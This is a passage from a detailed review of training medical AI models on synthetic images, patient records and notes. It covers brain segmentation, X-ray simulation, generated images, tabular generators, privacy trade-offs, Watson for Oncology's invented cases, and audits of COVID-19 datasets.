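Dice runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. If the expert marks 100 voxels, the network marks 80, and 60 are in both, Dice is 120/180, or 0.67. Errors at the edge lower Dice more in small structures. If the network draws a cube one voxel too far to the left, Dice is 0.67 for a cube three voxels wide and 0.97 for one 30 voxels wide.

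Billot and colleagues compared SynthSeg with networks trained on real T1 scans. On held-out scans from a collection used to train those networks, SynthSeg had a mean Dice of 0.88 and the real-data networks had 0.91. On four other sets of T1 scans, SynthSeg scored 0.025 higher on average than a real-data network of the same design. It scored 0.86 on T2 scans and 0.76 on CT, though there were only six CT scans. The lead on T1 scans is weak evidence that SynthSeg is more accurate, because most of the reference outlines came from a program that itself scores only 0.85 to 0.88. The researchers therefore treat all scores above 0.85 as equally good.

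Retraining the network for each type of scan on more realistic images, with simulated brightness and resolution to match, lowered the Dice score by 0.026 on average. Leaving out the random warping lowered it by 0.043.

However, randomly warping the label maps from 20 people did not produce enough brains with large ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces that expand as the brain shrinks. For the 30 people with the largest ventricles in one test set, a network trained on those 20 people's maps scored 0.047 lower than one trained on 1,000 additional maps, half of them from a study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease.

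### Simulated X-rays

Simulation also suits X-rays taken during surgery. According to *Rapid patient-specific neural networks for intraoperative X-ray to volume registration*, hospitals often do not save these images and almost never record the machine's exact position, which a network guiding the surgeon has to work out. Software can instead trace simulated rays through a patient's CT scan to compute the X-ray a machine would take from any angle, so the developer knows the machine's position exactly.

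*SyntheX* (Gao, Killeen and colleagues, 2022) scaled up this kind of simulation, and a journal version followed as *Synthetic data accelerates the development of generalizable learning-based algorithms* (2023). SyntheX produced 10,000 hip X-rays from 20 CT scans, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2023). With an average of 500 images per scan, a set like this can vary widely in viewpoint and appearance but much less in anatomy.

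Other systems randomize different parts of the process. *Intraoperative 2D/3D Image Registration via Differentiable X-ray Rendering* (2023) multiplies bone density by a random factor between 1 and 10, so bones range from normal brightness to very bright white. *AnyCXR* (2025) also varies the density within each bone and in soft tissue. *Patient-Agnostic Synthetic Pretraining for Efficient Patient-Specific Intraoperative 2D/3D Registration* (2026) alters the finished image by adding noise, rotating the detector and covering parts of it, so the software does not have to identify the bones first.

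The review *CAI4CAI* (2019) warned that networks trained on naive simulations do not transfer to clinical images, and that testing only on synthetic images severely overestimates how accurate a model will be in use.

### Sampling from a generative model

Developers can also train a generative model on real images and use it to create new ones. Besides the adversarial networks described earlier, many now use diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real images. It can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until an image appears, guided by a label or written description. Khosravi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetically enhanced*, note that adversarial networks can get stuck producing very similar images, while diffusion models produce more variety but are slow.

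A simulator builds the image from the label, so the label is correct, whereas a generative model is prompted with the label and may produce an image that doesn't match it. A simulator can also create images unlike any in a real collection, but a generative model's output mostly resembles its training data.

Khosravi and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 72,053 chest X-rays from CheXpert, along with each patient's age, sex, race and 14 diagnostic labels. They used it to generate ten synthetic versions of each X-ray. Classifiers trained only on synthetic images matched those trained on the original X-rays when the synthetic set was two to three times as large, so each synthetic image was less useful for training than a real one.

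### Three hundred generated images per diagnosis

Few hospitals have 72,053 X-rays to train a generator on. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether a general-purpose program could supply the images instead. They used Nano Banana, which generates and edits pictures from written instructions. For each of three diagnoses, they requested 300 images, half with the disease and half without. They trained a network on 220 of these, used 30 for validation and kept 50 for an internal test, then tested the network on real images.

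| Task and real test set | Test images | AUC, synthetic-only | AUC, real-data comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, children's X-rays | 5,856 | 0.792 | 0.845 |
| Pneumonia, RSNA X-rays | 14,863 | 0.877 | 0.908 |
| Kidney stones, CT | 4,122 | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Retinal detachment, public photographs | 1,149 | 0.963 | 0.937 |
| Retinal detachment, private photographs | 141 | 0.663 | 0.628 |

For pneumonia and kidney stones, Peng and colleagues compared the synthetic-only network with one of the same design trained on the same number of real images. For retinal detachment, they compared it with VisionFM, a large model built for eye images, which they fine-tuned on real photographs. They found no statistically significant difference in the pneumonia and kidney stone tests or on the public retinal photographs. This does not show that the two kinds of training are equally good, and they acknowledge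 that they did not design the study to show it. The network trained on real images scored higher in all three comparisons that used equal numbers of training images. For kidney stones, the confidence interval for the synthetic-only network ran from 0.60 to 0.82.

The X-ray baseline was also weak, because it used only 220 real X-rays when public collections contain hundreds of thousands. In another part of the study, a chest X-ray model the researchers adapted with 2,000 real images had an AUC of 0.965 on 200 RSNA images. The RSNA test was easier than clinical practice, because the researchers excluded patients whose lungs were abnormal in other ways and counted every lung opacity as pneumonia.

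The children's X-rays appear to be the Guangzhou collection that many COVID-19 developers used as controls, since the number of images matches. The generated X-rays showed adults, which may partly explain the lower score on this set.

The scores depended partly on how the researchers prepared the images. Nano Banana put a watermark on every image, and most of its chest X-rays showed more of the body than real ones do. Cropping off the lowest 30% of each X-ray removed the watermark and brought the field of view closer to clinical practice. This raised the AUC from 0.643 to 0.792 on the children's X-rays, but only from 0.865 to 0.877 on the RSNA set. Since the watermark was on images of both sick and healthy patients, its presence alone could not have predicted the label. The wider field of view may therefore have lowered the scores more than the watermark did, but the crop changed both, so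 the experiment cannot separate their effects. Cropping made no significant difference to the results for retinal photographs, where the watermark lay outside the image of the eye.

On held-out synthetic images, the AUC was 0.994 for pneumonia and 0.995 for retinal detachment, so an internal test alone would not have revealed any of these differences.

Calibration was less consistent than ranking. The synthetic-only networks were better calibrated than the real-data ones in one of the pneumonia tests and for kidney stones, but they generally overestimated risk in the other tests. Balanced training data may partly explain the overestimates, since only 11% of the public retinal photographs showed a detachment. The real-data network had better calibration and net benefit on the RSNA set.

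### Artificial microbleeds in real brains

Cerebral microbleeds are deposits of old blood a few millimetres wide that appear as dark spots on some MRI scans. In *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer in Cerebral Microbleed Generation and Segmentation*, Hsu, Lai and colleagues (2026) simulated microbleeds by taking real scans of people who had none and drawing five dark ellipsoids with soft edges at random positions in each brain. They compared networks trained on these scans with networks trained on real microbleeds, testing both on 52 other scans from the same hospital, half of which had microbleeds.

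| Training scans | Network | Dice | Microbleeds found | False positives per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 real | 3D U-Net | 0.688 | 85% | 1.13 |
| 20 real | 3D U-Net | 0.660 | 81% | 1.38 |
| 75 synthetic | 3D U-Net | 0.576 | 75% | 1.42 |
| 78 real and 75 synthetic | 3D U-Net | 0.656 | 88% | 1.79 |
| 78 real | nnU-Net | 0.777 | 86% | 0.50 |
| 75 synthetic | nnU-Net | 0.240 | 27% | 0.19 |

When trained on synthetic scans, the 3D U-Net, a fairly small network, reached 83.7% of the Dice score it achieved when trained on real ones. But nnU-Net, a program that adapts its settings to each dataset, did much better on real scans, and the 3D U-Net trained on synthetic scans reached only 74% of that score. Training on 20 real scans also beat training on any of the synthetic sets. Adding more synthetic scans made little difference, with a Dice score of 0.587 for 20 scans, 0.599 for 40 and 0.576 for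 75.

After training on synthetic scans, nnU-Net missed nearly three-quarters of the real microbleeds but raised few false alarms. It may have learned to recognise a feature specific to the drawn ellipsoids, which theory suggests can happen. Hsu and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, since the two programs differ in size, preprocessing and training. A developer without real test scans would have had good reason to choose nnU-Net, because it is widely used and performed best when trained on real data.

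The networks are less convincing as screening tools. If a single detected spot counts as a positive result, the 3D U-Net trained on synthetic images wrongly flagged 18 of the 26 people without microbleeds. The same network trained on real scans flagged 11, and nnU-Net trained on real scans flagged three.

### Rare diseases in children's faces

Some rare genetic diseases affect the shape of a child's face. Feng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?*, trained six types of network to identify 103 such conditions from photographs. A diffusion method that learns from a few real photographs generated 100 synthetic faces for each condition. They ranked these faces by similarity to real patients and trained the networks on the top 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 or 10,000. The table gives the share of real test photographs for which the network's first answer was correct.

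| Network | Real photographs only | Best synthetic set | 10,000 synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 6.9% | 7.1% | 3.5% |
| DenseNet | 15.9% | 11.5% | 4.4% |
| FaceNet | 9.9% | 13.3% | 9.7% |
| VGG | 11.7% | 10.6% | 7.1% |
| Swin-T | 14.3% | 12.4% | 5.3% |
| CLIP | 3.1% | 10.6% | 5.3% |

Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time, so all the networks learned something, but none is accurate enough to diagnose a child. Training on synthetic images instead of real ones clearly improved accuracy for FaceNet and CLIP but clearly reduced it for DenseNet. CLIP's improvement is weak evidence for synthetic training because its accuracy with real images was so poor. A developer free to choose any network would do better with DenseNet trained on real photographs than with any network trained on synthetic ones.

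The differences are also uncertain. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 113 photographs, in which case FaceNet's lead would be about four more correct answers. The middle column is slightly biased towards synthetic data, because it shows the best of five results on the test photographs.

Accuracy fell for every network when the training set grew from 8,000 to 10,000 synthetic faces. Feng and colleagues suggest that the extra images were redundant or of lower quality. The faces were ranked by how closely they resembled real patients, and the last 2,000 added were the least similar, so the experiment cannot show whether adding more faces lowers accuracy by itself. Selecting faces at random for each set size would have tested that.

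### Real patients behind the synthetic images

None of these projects did without real patients. Their data entered through the generator, the selection of images or the tuning of the network.

| Study | Real data behind the synthetic images | Could these include test patients? | Real cases used for tuning or selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billot and colleagues | Brain maps of 1,020 people | No | Scans of seven people |
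| Khosravi and colleagues | 72,053 X-rays | No, but one test set came from the same collection | A tenth of the real training X-rays |
| Peng and colleagues | Nano Banana's training data, contents unknown | Possibly, for public test sets | None reported |
| Hsu and colleagues | 75 scans without microbleeds, and measurements of real microbleeds | No | None for the main synthetic result |
| Feng and colleagues | Photographs of patients with each condition | Not stated | Real faces, to rank the synthetic ones |

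Hsu and colleagues set the typical size, shape and darkness of their ellipsoids using real microbleeds in the training scans. A hospital with no annotated cases would have to take these values from elsewhere. Using real cases to choose among the trained networks raised Dice only from 0.576 to 0.585.

Testing on images that the generator was trained on is a form of data leakage. *medigan*, a paper on a library of ready-made generators, says that to avoid this, the generator should be trained only on the data used to train the task model, or on an entirely different dataset. Nobody outside the company that built a general-purpose generator can check whether it meets this rule, and Peng and colleagues warn that one such generator, Nano Banana, may have been trained on public medical images.

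Peng and colleagues' private retinal photographs allow a partial check on whether the public score was inflated, because a generator is much less likely to have trained on them. The AUC fell from 0.963 on public photographs to 0.663 on private ones, which is consistent with inflation. But VisionFM's AUC fell slightly more, from 0.937 to 0.628, so Peng and colleagues think the private cases were probably harder. That is reasonable, although VisionFM may also have trained on some public images. The private set contained only 30 detachments, too few to determine which explanation is right.

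In *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked for copying by comparing 1,727 synthetic faces with 558 real test photographs, and found no duplicates. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the typical similarity between a synthetic face and its nearest test photograph was 0.59, compared with 0.67 for real training photographs. This makes outright copying unlikely, but Liao and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the generator learned from the test patients without reproducing any of them.

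### Missing and invented disease

A generated image can look convincing and still have the wrong label. Peng and colleagues used Nano Banana to generate ultrasound images of the neck arteries of people with a higher or lower body mass index. An expert rated the images 4 out of 5 for plausibility. But when the expert tried to tell which image in each of 50 pairs showed the person with the higher body mass index, they got 18 right and 16 wrong, and could not decide on the other 16.

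The generator also sometimes drew large deposits or severe narrowing in the arteries when the instructions specified only an older patient. A network trained on such images could learn that old age always comes with diseased arteries. The researchers therefore instructed the generator to avoid stereotypical depictions of severe disease. In images that combined anatomy with blood flow, the narrowing visible in the artery did not always match the flow measurements beside it.

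Poor realism is especially harmful when it affects only one class. The expert who reviewed the CT images rated those without kidney stones 4.92 out of 5 and those with stones 3.40, and noted that some stones looked too round or artificial. A network could learn to detect artificial-looking stones, which would raise its score on an internal test. The researchers had the program redraw ten poor images according to the expert's comments, and their average rating rose from 3.10 to 4.30. They do not report whether training on corrected images improves detection in real patients.

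Simulations can leave out part of the disease too. Hsu and colleagues simulated microbleeds only up to 6 mm wide, although they annotated real ones up to 10 mm. The 3D U-Net trained on synthetic data found 78% of microbleeds larger than 40 cubic millimetres, compared with 95% for the one trained on real data. The gap was smaller for every other size. The size limit may partly explain this gap, but chance probably contributed, because a network trained on 40 synthetic scans instead of 75 found 88% of these large microbleeds.

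### Adding synthetic images to real ones

Most developers who have some real images would add synthetic ones to them rather than train on synthetic images alone. The gains from adding synthetic images have usually been small. Khosravi and colleagues added ten synthetic X-rays for every real one, and the AUC rose by at most 0.02 on both internal and external tests.

Adding synthetic CheXpert images to real ones from MIMIC-CXR produced a larger gain, raising the AUC from 0.76 to 0.80. However, this was on the paper's "internal" test set, apparently the held-out CheXpert patients. The generator was trained on other CheXpert patients, so the synthetic images probably carried information about the hospital the test patients came from. This could be a useful way for two hospitals to share data, but the result does not show that the model would do better at a third.

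For microbleeds, a network trained on 78 real scans and 75 synthetic ones found slightly more lesions than one trained on the real scans alone, but produced over 50% more false positives. *Impact of synthetic data on training a deep learning model*, which used contrast-enhanced breast X-rays with artificial lesions drawn in, reports a similar trade-off. When real cases were few, adding synthetic ones increased sensitivity but reduced precision, the share of detections that are correct. Lowering a network's cut-off has the same effect and needs no synthetic data. Hsu and colleagues used one fixed cut-off, so their results do not show whether mixing real and synthetic data achieved more than lowering the cut-off would have.

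Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy for particular diseases falls. Liao and colleagues added up to 1,727 synthetic faces to 1,289 real photographs of patients with ten genetic disorders. The accuracy of one model rose from 89.2% to at most 90.2%, which is less than the variation between training runs. The accuracy of the other, which also uses clinical notes, rose from 68.8% to 74.3%. Its accuracy rose by 16 percentage points for KBG syndrome but fell for three disorders, including by nearly four points for Rubinstein-Taybi syndrome. The researchers chose the final version of each model by its score on the test photographs, so all the accuracies are somewhat too high. They point out that the synthetic faces had no clinical notes, so the second model's gain may not come from the number of faces alone.

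Peng and colleagues estimated people's age group from ultrasound images of the neck arteries, with 7,132 real images for training. Adding 120 synthetic images of people aged 40 to 44 raised the AUC from 0.719 to 0.747. This is a surprisingly large gain from enlarging the training set by less than 2%, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the result needs repeating. Replacing 240 real images with synthetic ones left the AUC about the same, at 0.729.

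Researchers outside medicine have also found that larger synthetic sets do not always help. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, attribute this to networks learning the artifacts of image generation. Their method penalises the network during training when pixels outside the object affect its answer, which is possible because the developer knows which pixels belong to the object and which the software added around it. A similar penalty might suit lesions drawn into real scans, where the developer knows each lesion's exact position, but their experiments did not use medical images.

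### When synthetic-only training works

Synthetic-only training has worked best when developers could specify exactly what the network should recognise. Brain structures have known positions and shapes, and SynthSeg's labels were correct by construction. Microbleeds are small and simple, and they barely affect the tissue around them. Hsu and colleagues warn against assuming that their method would work for brain tumours, which are much more complex. Developers using a general-purpose generator specify the disease only in words and have to check whether the image shows it.

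Real anatomy also seems to help. SynthSeg used maps of real brains, and the microbleed simulation used real scans as backgrounds, so neither required generating all of a patient's anatomy. The simulated variation still has to cover differences between hospitals and between patients, as the results for people with large ventricles show. Generated images also need the same framing as clinical ones, without borders or watermarks.

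The choice of network can matter as much as the images. nnU-Net failed where a simpler network worked, and nothing in these studies would have predicted it, so developers need real, labelled cases for testing. Hsu and colleagues tested on 52 real scans, but training on 20 real scans was enough to produce a better network than any of their synthetic sets did. A hospital with that many annotated scans may do better to train on some of them. Synthetic-only training makes more sense when real cases cannot leave the hospital that holds them, the situation Khosravi and colleagues had in mind. Another institution could then train a model on synthetic images and send it to the hospital for testing on the real ones.

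## Models trained on synthetic records, notes and invented cases

Hospitals also generate synthetic patient records, usually so that outside researchers can work without seeing real ones. Most are tables in which each row lists one patient's age, blood pressure, diagnosis and other details. Some recent studies tested models on real patients from the same database that the generator had learned from. Models trained on the synthetic tables predicted these patients' outcomes almost as well as models trained on real records. In South Korea, models trained on synthetic cancer records and tested at a different hospital generally did worse than models trained on that hospital's own patients.

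### Training on synthetic patients and testing on real ones

The standard test is called "train on synthetic, test on real". Researchers split the real patients into a training group and a test group, and train the generator on the training group alone. They then train one model on the generator's synthetic patients and another of the same type on the real training group, and score both on the real test group. Nanevski, Mohebi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care*, explain that if the two scores are close, the synthetic data can be a good proxy for the original. *Should we synthesize more than we need* set aside 10,000 real records for testing and averaged the AUC over ten synthetic datasets from each generator, so that the result did not depend on one lucky dataset.

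*Modeling of longitudinal immune profiles reveals distinct immunogenic signatures* examines immune responses to COVID-19 vaccines in people with HIV. The researchers modeled each class of patients as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and drew artificial patients from it. In each round of cross-validation, they refitted the clusters using only that round's training patients. They then trained random forests on the artificial and the real patients.

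| Score on the same real patients | Trained on real data | Trained on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 92.8% |
| Errors per 1,000 patients | 55 | 72 |

The AUC barely changed, but the model trained on synthetic data made about 30% more errors. A different cut-off might have avoided some of them. The task was also very easy, which left little room for the two models to differ.

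*Anonymized but Useful Synthetic Tabular Health Data* used TabDiff, a diffusion model for tables, to generate 745,380 synthetic records. A model trained on these records to predict which patients would fall had a macro F1 of 0.56 on real test patients, compared with 0.61 for a model trained on the original data. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number, and macro F1 averages it over the two classes, patients who fall and patients who do not.

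The difference between these scores is larger than it looks, because even a useless model would score above zero on this measure. In two hospital datasets that Nanevski and colleagues used, 1% and 14% of patients fell, so a model that predicts that nobody will fall would have a macro F1 of 0.50 or 0.46. If the fall rate here was similar, training on synthetic data removed between a third and a half of the model's advantage over that simple rule. Both models performed poorly, and weak models can easily have similar scores.

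The comparison also fails if the generator has learned from the test patients. *Generative models and synthetic data in clinical prediction models* demonstrates a workflow in which the researcher tests the model on the same records that the generator learned to imitate. The same data leakage occurs with generated images.

### No best generator

Nanevski and colleagues compared 11 generators on nine datasets, and none was best on all of them. They could not predict the best generator from a dataset's properties, such as its size and class balance, but nine datasets are too few to rule out that it can be done. In the main comparison, they ran each generator only once per dataset, and one of the nine "original" datasets was itself a synthetic copy of heart failure records. They dropped another generator, TabPFGen, because its output consisted mostly of two repeated rows and often contained only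 one of the two classes.

The ranking of generators can also depend on which model someone trains on the synthetic data. *InterGenEHR+* (2026) reports a test of predicting in-hospital death among patients on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. One generator gave the highest average AUC with logistic regression and decision trees, and another gave the highest with a neural network. A hospital that releases a single synthetic dataset cannot know which kind of model its users will train.

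*High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million-Patient Diabetes Cohort* (Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent studies and had the most encouraging result. It used the records of nearly a million people with diabetes in Andalusia. The researchers trained the generator on 80% of these people and kept the rest for testing. Models trained only on synthetic patients predicted chronic kidney disease about as well as models trained on real ones. Adding synthetic patients to the real ones did not improve predictions, which the researchers attribute to the size of the real dataset. Institutions with this much data have the least need for synthetic data in their own models, and few others have enough patients to train a generator on this scale.

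### Good averages and poor subgroups

A generator can match every column of a table and still produce poor training data. Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026), in *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, tested four generators on PRIME-CVD, a cohort of 50,000 adults, 4% of whom have a cardiovascular event within five years. The cohort serves as the real data in this experiment but is itself simulated from Australian statistics, so the researchers know exactly how its variables depend on one another.

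All four generators reproduced the overall distributions, although two produced too narrow a range of blood pressure and body mass index. Kuo and colleagues then trained risk models on the synthetic cohorts and checked their calibration on PRIME-CVD by measuring how far the calibration slope was from its ideal value of 1. The distance was 0.048 after training on data from the best generator, an adversarial network, compared with 0.065 after training on PRIME-CVD itself.

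The result changed when they divided the cohort into five groups by how disadvantaged people's neighbourhoods were.

| Training data | Group 1 (most disadvantaged) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 (least disadvantaged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME-CVD | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial network | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Adversarial network with autoencoder | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
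| Diffusion model | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Masked model | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The adversarial network's slope was further from 1 in every group than in the whole cohort, which can happen because a slope of 0.8 in one group and 1.2 in another can average out to 1. The distance from 1 doesn't show the direction of the error, so a distance of 0.99 means a slope close to either 0 or 2. With a slope near 0, people with a high predicted risk have about as many events as people with a low predicted risk. The model trained on PRIME-CVD had a small advantage because the researchers tested it on its own training data, but with about 2,000 events and few variables, overfitting can't explain differences this large.

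When Ortuño and colleagues looked at men and women separately, they also found problems in their diabetes data that the standard measures had not revealed. *A case study comparing anonymized and synthetic health insurance claims data* similarly reports that synthetic claims preserved most distributions and correlations but only partly reproduced the findings of the original study. A single AUC for all test patients would not reveal miscalibration or poor performance in a subgroup. If the test group is large enough, researchers can check for both without extra data, because they already have the predictions and outcomes.

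### Rare diagnoses

*Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared five generators of diagnosis codes trained on MIMIC-III, a database of hospital patients. The share of patients with each code in the data from one generator, MedGAN, closely matched the share in the real data (R² of 0.98). But a classifier could tell MedGAN's patients from real ones about 97% of the time, according to the paper's score, probably because MedGAN had combined diagnoses in ways that do not occur in real patients.

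All five generators matched the real frequencies well for the most common tenth of codes, but hardly at all for the rarest. R² depends mostly on the codes that many patients have, so a generator can leave out a disease that affects one person in 5,000 and still score almost as high. In samples of 10,000 synthetic patients, the generators produced between 21% and 55% of the codes found in the real data. A sample of 10,000 real patients would also lack some of the rarest codes, so these figures somewhat overstate the loss.

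Many earlier studies could not detect this loss because they had merged 6,955 codes into 1,071 broader ones. Merging puts diabetes with kidney complications in the same category as diabetes without them, and a model of kidney disease would need to distinguish the two. The train-on-synthetic, test-on-real comparison can also miss the loss, because rare diagnoses barely affect the overall score. If a diagnosis affects two of 10,000 test patients, a model that is wrong about both scores almost the same as one that is right.

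### Privacy and performance

Rare diagnoses also make people easier to identify. Jiang and colleagues simulated an attacker who tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the generator's training data. The attacker generally did little better than chance, but succeeded more often when the data included rarer codes. A generator that reproduces unusual patients accurately is therefore more useful for predicting rare outcomes but more likely to expose those patients. In the worst case, it could produce near copies of real records (*Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?*).

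Differential privacy is a formal protection against this. It limits how much any one patient can affect the generator, usually by adding noise during training. A parameter, ε, sets the strength of the protection. Including a patient's record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most *e*^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. This limit also makes it hard for the generator to learn patterns that only a few patients share.

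*Benchmarking privacy and utility in synthetic tabular cohorts for Alzheimer's disease research* reports that, in one cohort, TableDiffusion with ε = 1 had the best privacy score (0.973) and the worst utility score (0.310). Synthpop, which has no formal privacy protection, had the best utility (0.770) and the worst privacy (0.759). The noise added to protect privacy doesn't fully explain the difference in utility. In a second cohort, TableDiffusion had the second-lowest utility of all even with ε = 100, a setting that offers almost no formal protection. TableDiffusion may simply have been a poor generator for these data.

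Nanevski and colleagues found the same general trade-off, with the three differentially private generators mostly doing worse than the others on everything except privacy. Ortuño and colleagues also trained their generator with differential privacy, but their synthetic data still worked well, probably because no single person has much influence among nearly a million patients. The protection reduces the data's usefulness most for small hospitals and rare diseases.

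Kuo and colleagues doubt that the trade-off matters much yet, because they think current synthetic data are too unrealistic for privacy to be the main concern. If they are right, a generator may get a good privacy score only because it learned little about the patients.

### Synthetic records at another hospital

Jang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Applicability of Synthetic Data*, trained models to predict survival over seven years using data on 30,683 synthetic colorectal cancer patients. The synthetic data came from a generator trained on records from three large Korean institutions. The team tested the models on 2,170 real patients from a fourth hospital, who were very different from the synthetic patients.

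| Characteristic | Synthetic patients | Real patients at the fourth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Died within seven years | 6.3% | 19.9% |
| Adenocarcinoma, the usual type of tumour | 55.6% | 97.2% |
| Tumour had grown around nerves | 0.7% | 29.4% |
| No chemotherapy after surgery | 74.8% | 27.1% |

Jang and colleagues treat this as a difference between hospitals, and some of it must be. But nearly all colorectal cancers are adenocarcinomas everywhere, so the 55.6% looks more like an error in the generator or in the coding of the data. They had no model trained on the three institutions' real records to show how much of the loss came from synthesis and how much from the change of hospital.

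The researchers compared the models in 12 settings that differed in algorithm, resampling method and tuning goal. Models trained only on synthetic patients usually scored below models trained on the fourth hospital's own data, and never significantly above them. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are true across all cut-offs. Random guessing would score about 0.20, the share of patients who died.

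Synthetic data were more useful as a starting point. When the researchers trained a model on synthetic patients and then continued training on the hospital's own, the score rose in eight of the 12 settings, significantly in four. The best score was 0.54, a gain of 0.15 over hospital data alone. This gain is probably an overestimate, because it is the largest of 12 differences measured on the same test patients. Both models in that setting used random undersampling, which would have left the hospital-only model with roughly 500 patients to train on. Jang and colleagues conclude that synthetic data can complement local data but cannot replace them.

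### Synthetic clinical notes

Much of a patient's history exists only as text, and hospitals find text especially hard to share. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes an early attempt to generate discharge summaries. A clinician found the sections mostly in the right order, but consecutive sentences made little clinical sense together, and one note mentioned a "Hepatitis C deficiency". According to *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), Kweon and colleagues' Asclepius project had produced enough synthetic notes by 2023 to train clinical language models that anyone could share.

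*ASCRIBE* (2026) is a system that writes notes in Thai from conversations between doctors and patients. Its developers had few real conversations they could use, so they generated conversations to match notes written by physicians. They report competitive performance without training on additional real conversations. Simply mixing real and synthetic conversations gave inconsistent gains.

These scores are harder to interpret than an AUC. Predictions of death can be checked against whether each patient died, but many different notes could correctly summarise one conversation, so the developers need a formula to grade them. The two main formulas for ASCRIBE also served as rewards during training, so the model was trained to increase the same scores used to evaluate it. The developers acknowledge this, and that physicians have not yet tried the system in a user study.

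### Watson for Oncology

Doctors can also invent training cases. In 2012, IBM agreed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to train Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments. IBM said 230 hospitals were using it by 2018. In July of that year, the health news site STAT published an article based on slides that Andrew Norden, the deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had presented internally a year earlier.

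*IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (STAT, 2018) describes internal slides that attributed many of the program's errors to its training. Doctors at one hospital had made up the patients, and only one or two doctors had decided on the right treatment for each type of cancer. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many were needed. In one example, Watson recommended a drug that can cause fatal bleeding for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer who was already bleeding severely. The hospital said it believed this was part of a system test, not advice for a real patient, and the slides do not mention harm to any patient.

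Published studies made Watson look much better. The Daily Dot cites one from January 2018 in which Watson agreed with a hospital's panel of cancer specialists on more than 90% of breast cancer treatments. Studies like this measure concordance, which is how often the program and the doctors choose the same treatment. High concordance is some evidence that training on invented cases can carry over to ordinary decisions, but it does not show whether patients did better or whether any of the advice the doctors disagreed with was dangerous. Norden's slides described IBM's concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

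IBM told STAT that it had improved the program continuously, issuing 11 software releases in the past year and adding national guidelines for some cancers. Morris (2018) reported in *Fortune* that the company also called the criticism inaccurate and out of date. IBM did not dispute in either reply that the cases were invented, and the hospital confirmed that they were. The hospital said that the developers had started with historical patients in 2014, but that IBM then judged invented cases more suitable, because old records reflect outdated treatments and only the choices that doctors happened to make. That argument is reasonable, but it does not fit what an IBM senior vice president had said publicly two months before the article, that Watson "has ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results".

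The case is weaker evidence against invented training data than people often assume. Nobody trained a second version of Watson on real records for comparison, and real records from the same hospital would have contained many of the same treatment preferences. Two of the faults described in the slides, too few cases and too few doctors, could also occur with real patients. The doctors' method did lack an independent check on the labels, because the correct treatment for an invented patient was whatever the inventor chose. When a model predicts death from real records, the outcome does not depend on anyone's opinion.

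### Judging a synthetic record by eye

Errors are harder to spot in a row of a table than in an image. An expert who looked at generated CT scans could see that some of the kidney stones were too round. But a 63-year-old man with stage II colon cancer and no tumour growth around the nerves is a plausible patient. The Korean dataset is suspicious only because more than 99% of its patients have no such growth, which an expert could not tell from any single record.

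Reading synthetic records does catch some errors. *Synthetic Hospital* notes that medical experts reviewed generated patient records as early as 2017, and a doctor would certainly notice a contradiction such as a pregnant man. Simple rules can find many such contradictions automatically. For example, Ortuño and colleagues removed synthetic members of their diabetes cohort who had no diabetes diagnosis.

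*Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (2026) describes a test dataset made by staff who acted out the care of simulated patients in a hospital record system. It warns that such records can be too uniform, with unnaturally clean personal details and overly simple patterns of missing values. In real records, a missing blood test often means that the doctor saw no reason to order one, so the gap helps to predict how ill the patient is. A reader may prefer a synthetic record with every field filled in, but a model trained on such records cannot learn what a missing test suggests about the patient.

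## Audits of published models and public datasets

A developer who downloads a table or a folder of scans from a public website often cannot tell whether the patients are real, or whether some of them also appear in the test data. Several teams have therefore audited public datasets and the models trained on them. They examine the files and published papers, usually without retraining the models, so they can show that a reported accuracy is unsupported but cannot determine the true accuracy.

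### "Frankenstein datasets" in COVID-19 research

The best-known audit is *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts et al., 2021), which found children's X-rays among the controls in 16 COVID-19 papers. The reviewers started with 2,212 papers and examined in detail the 62 that passed a check on the quality of their methods and reporting. They still concluded that none of the models was fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods, biased data or both.

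A "Frankenstein dataset" is a collection that someone assembles from other datasets and releases under a new name. A developer may combine two such collections without realising that one contains the other, and then train and test a model on the same images. This fault differs from the shortcuts that COVID-19 networks learned from merged data, because duplicates can inflate a test score even if every source has the same share of sick patients.

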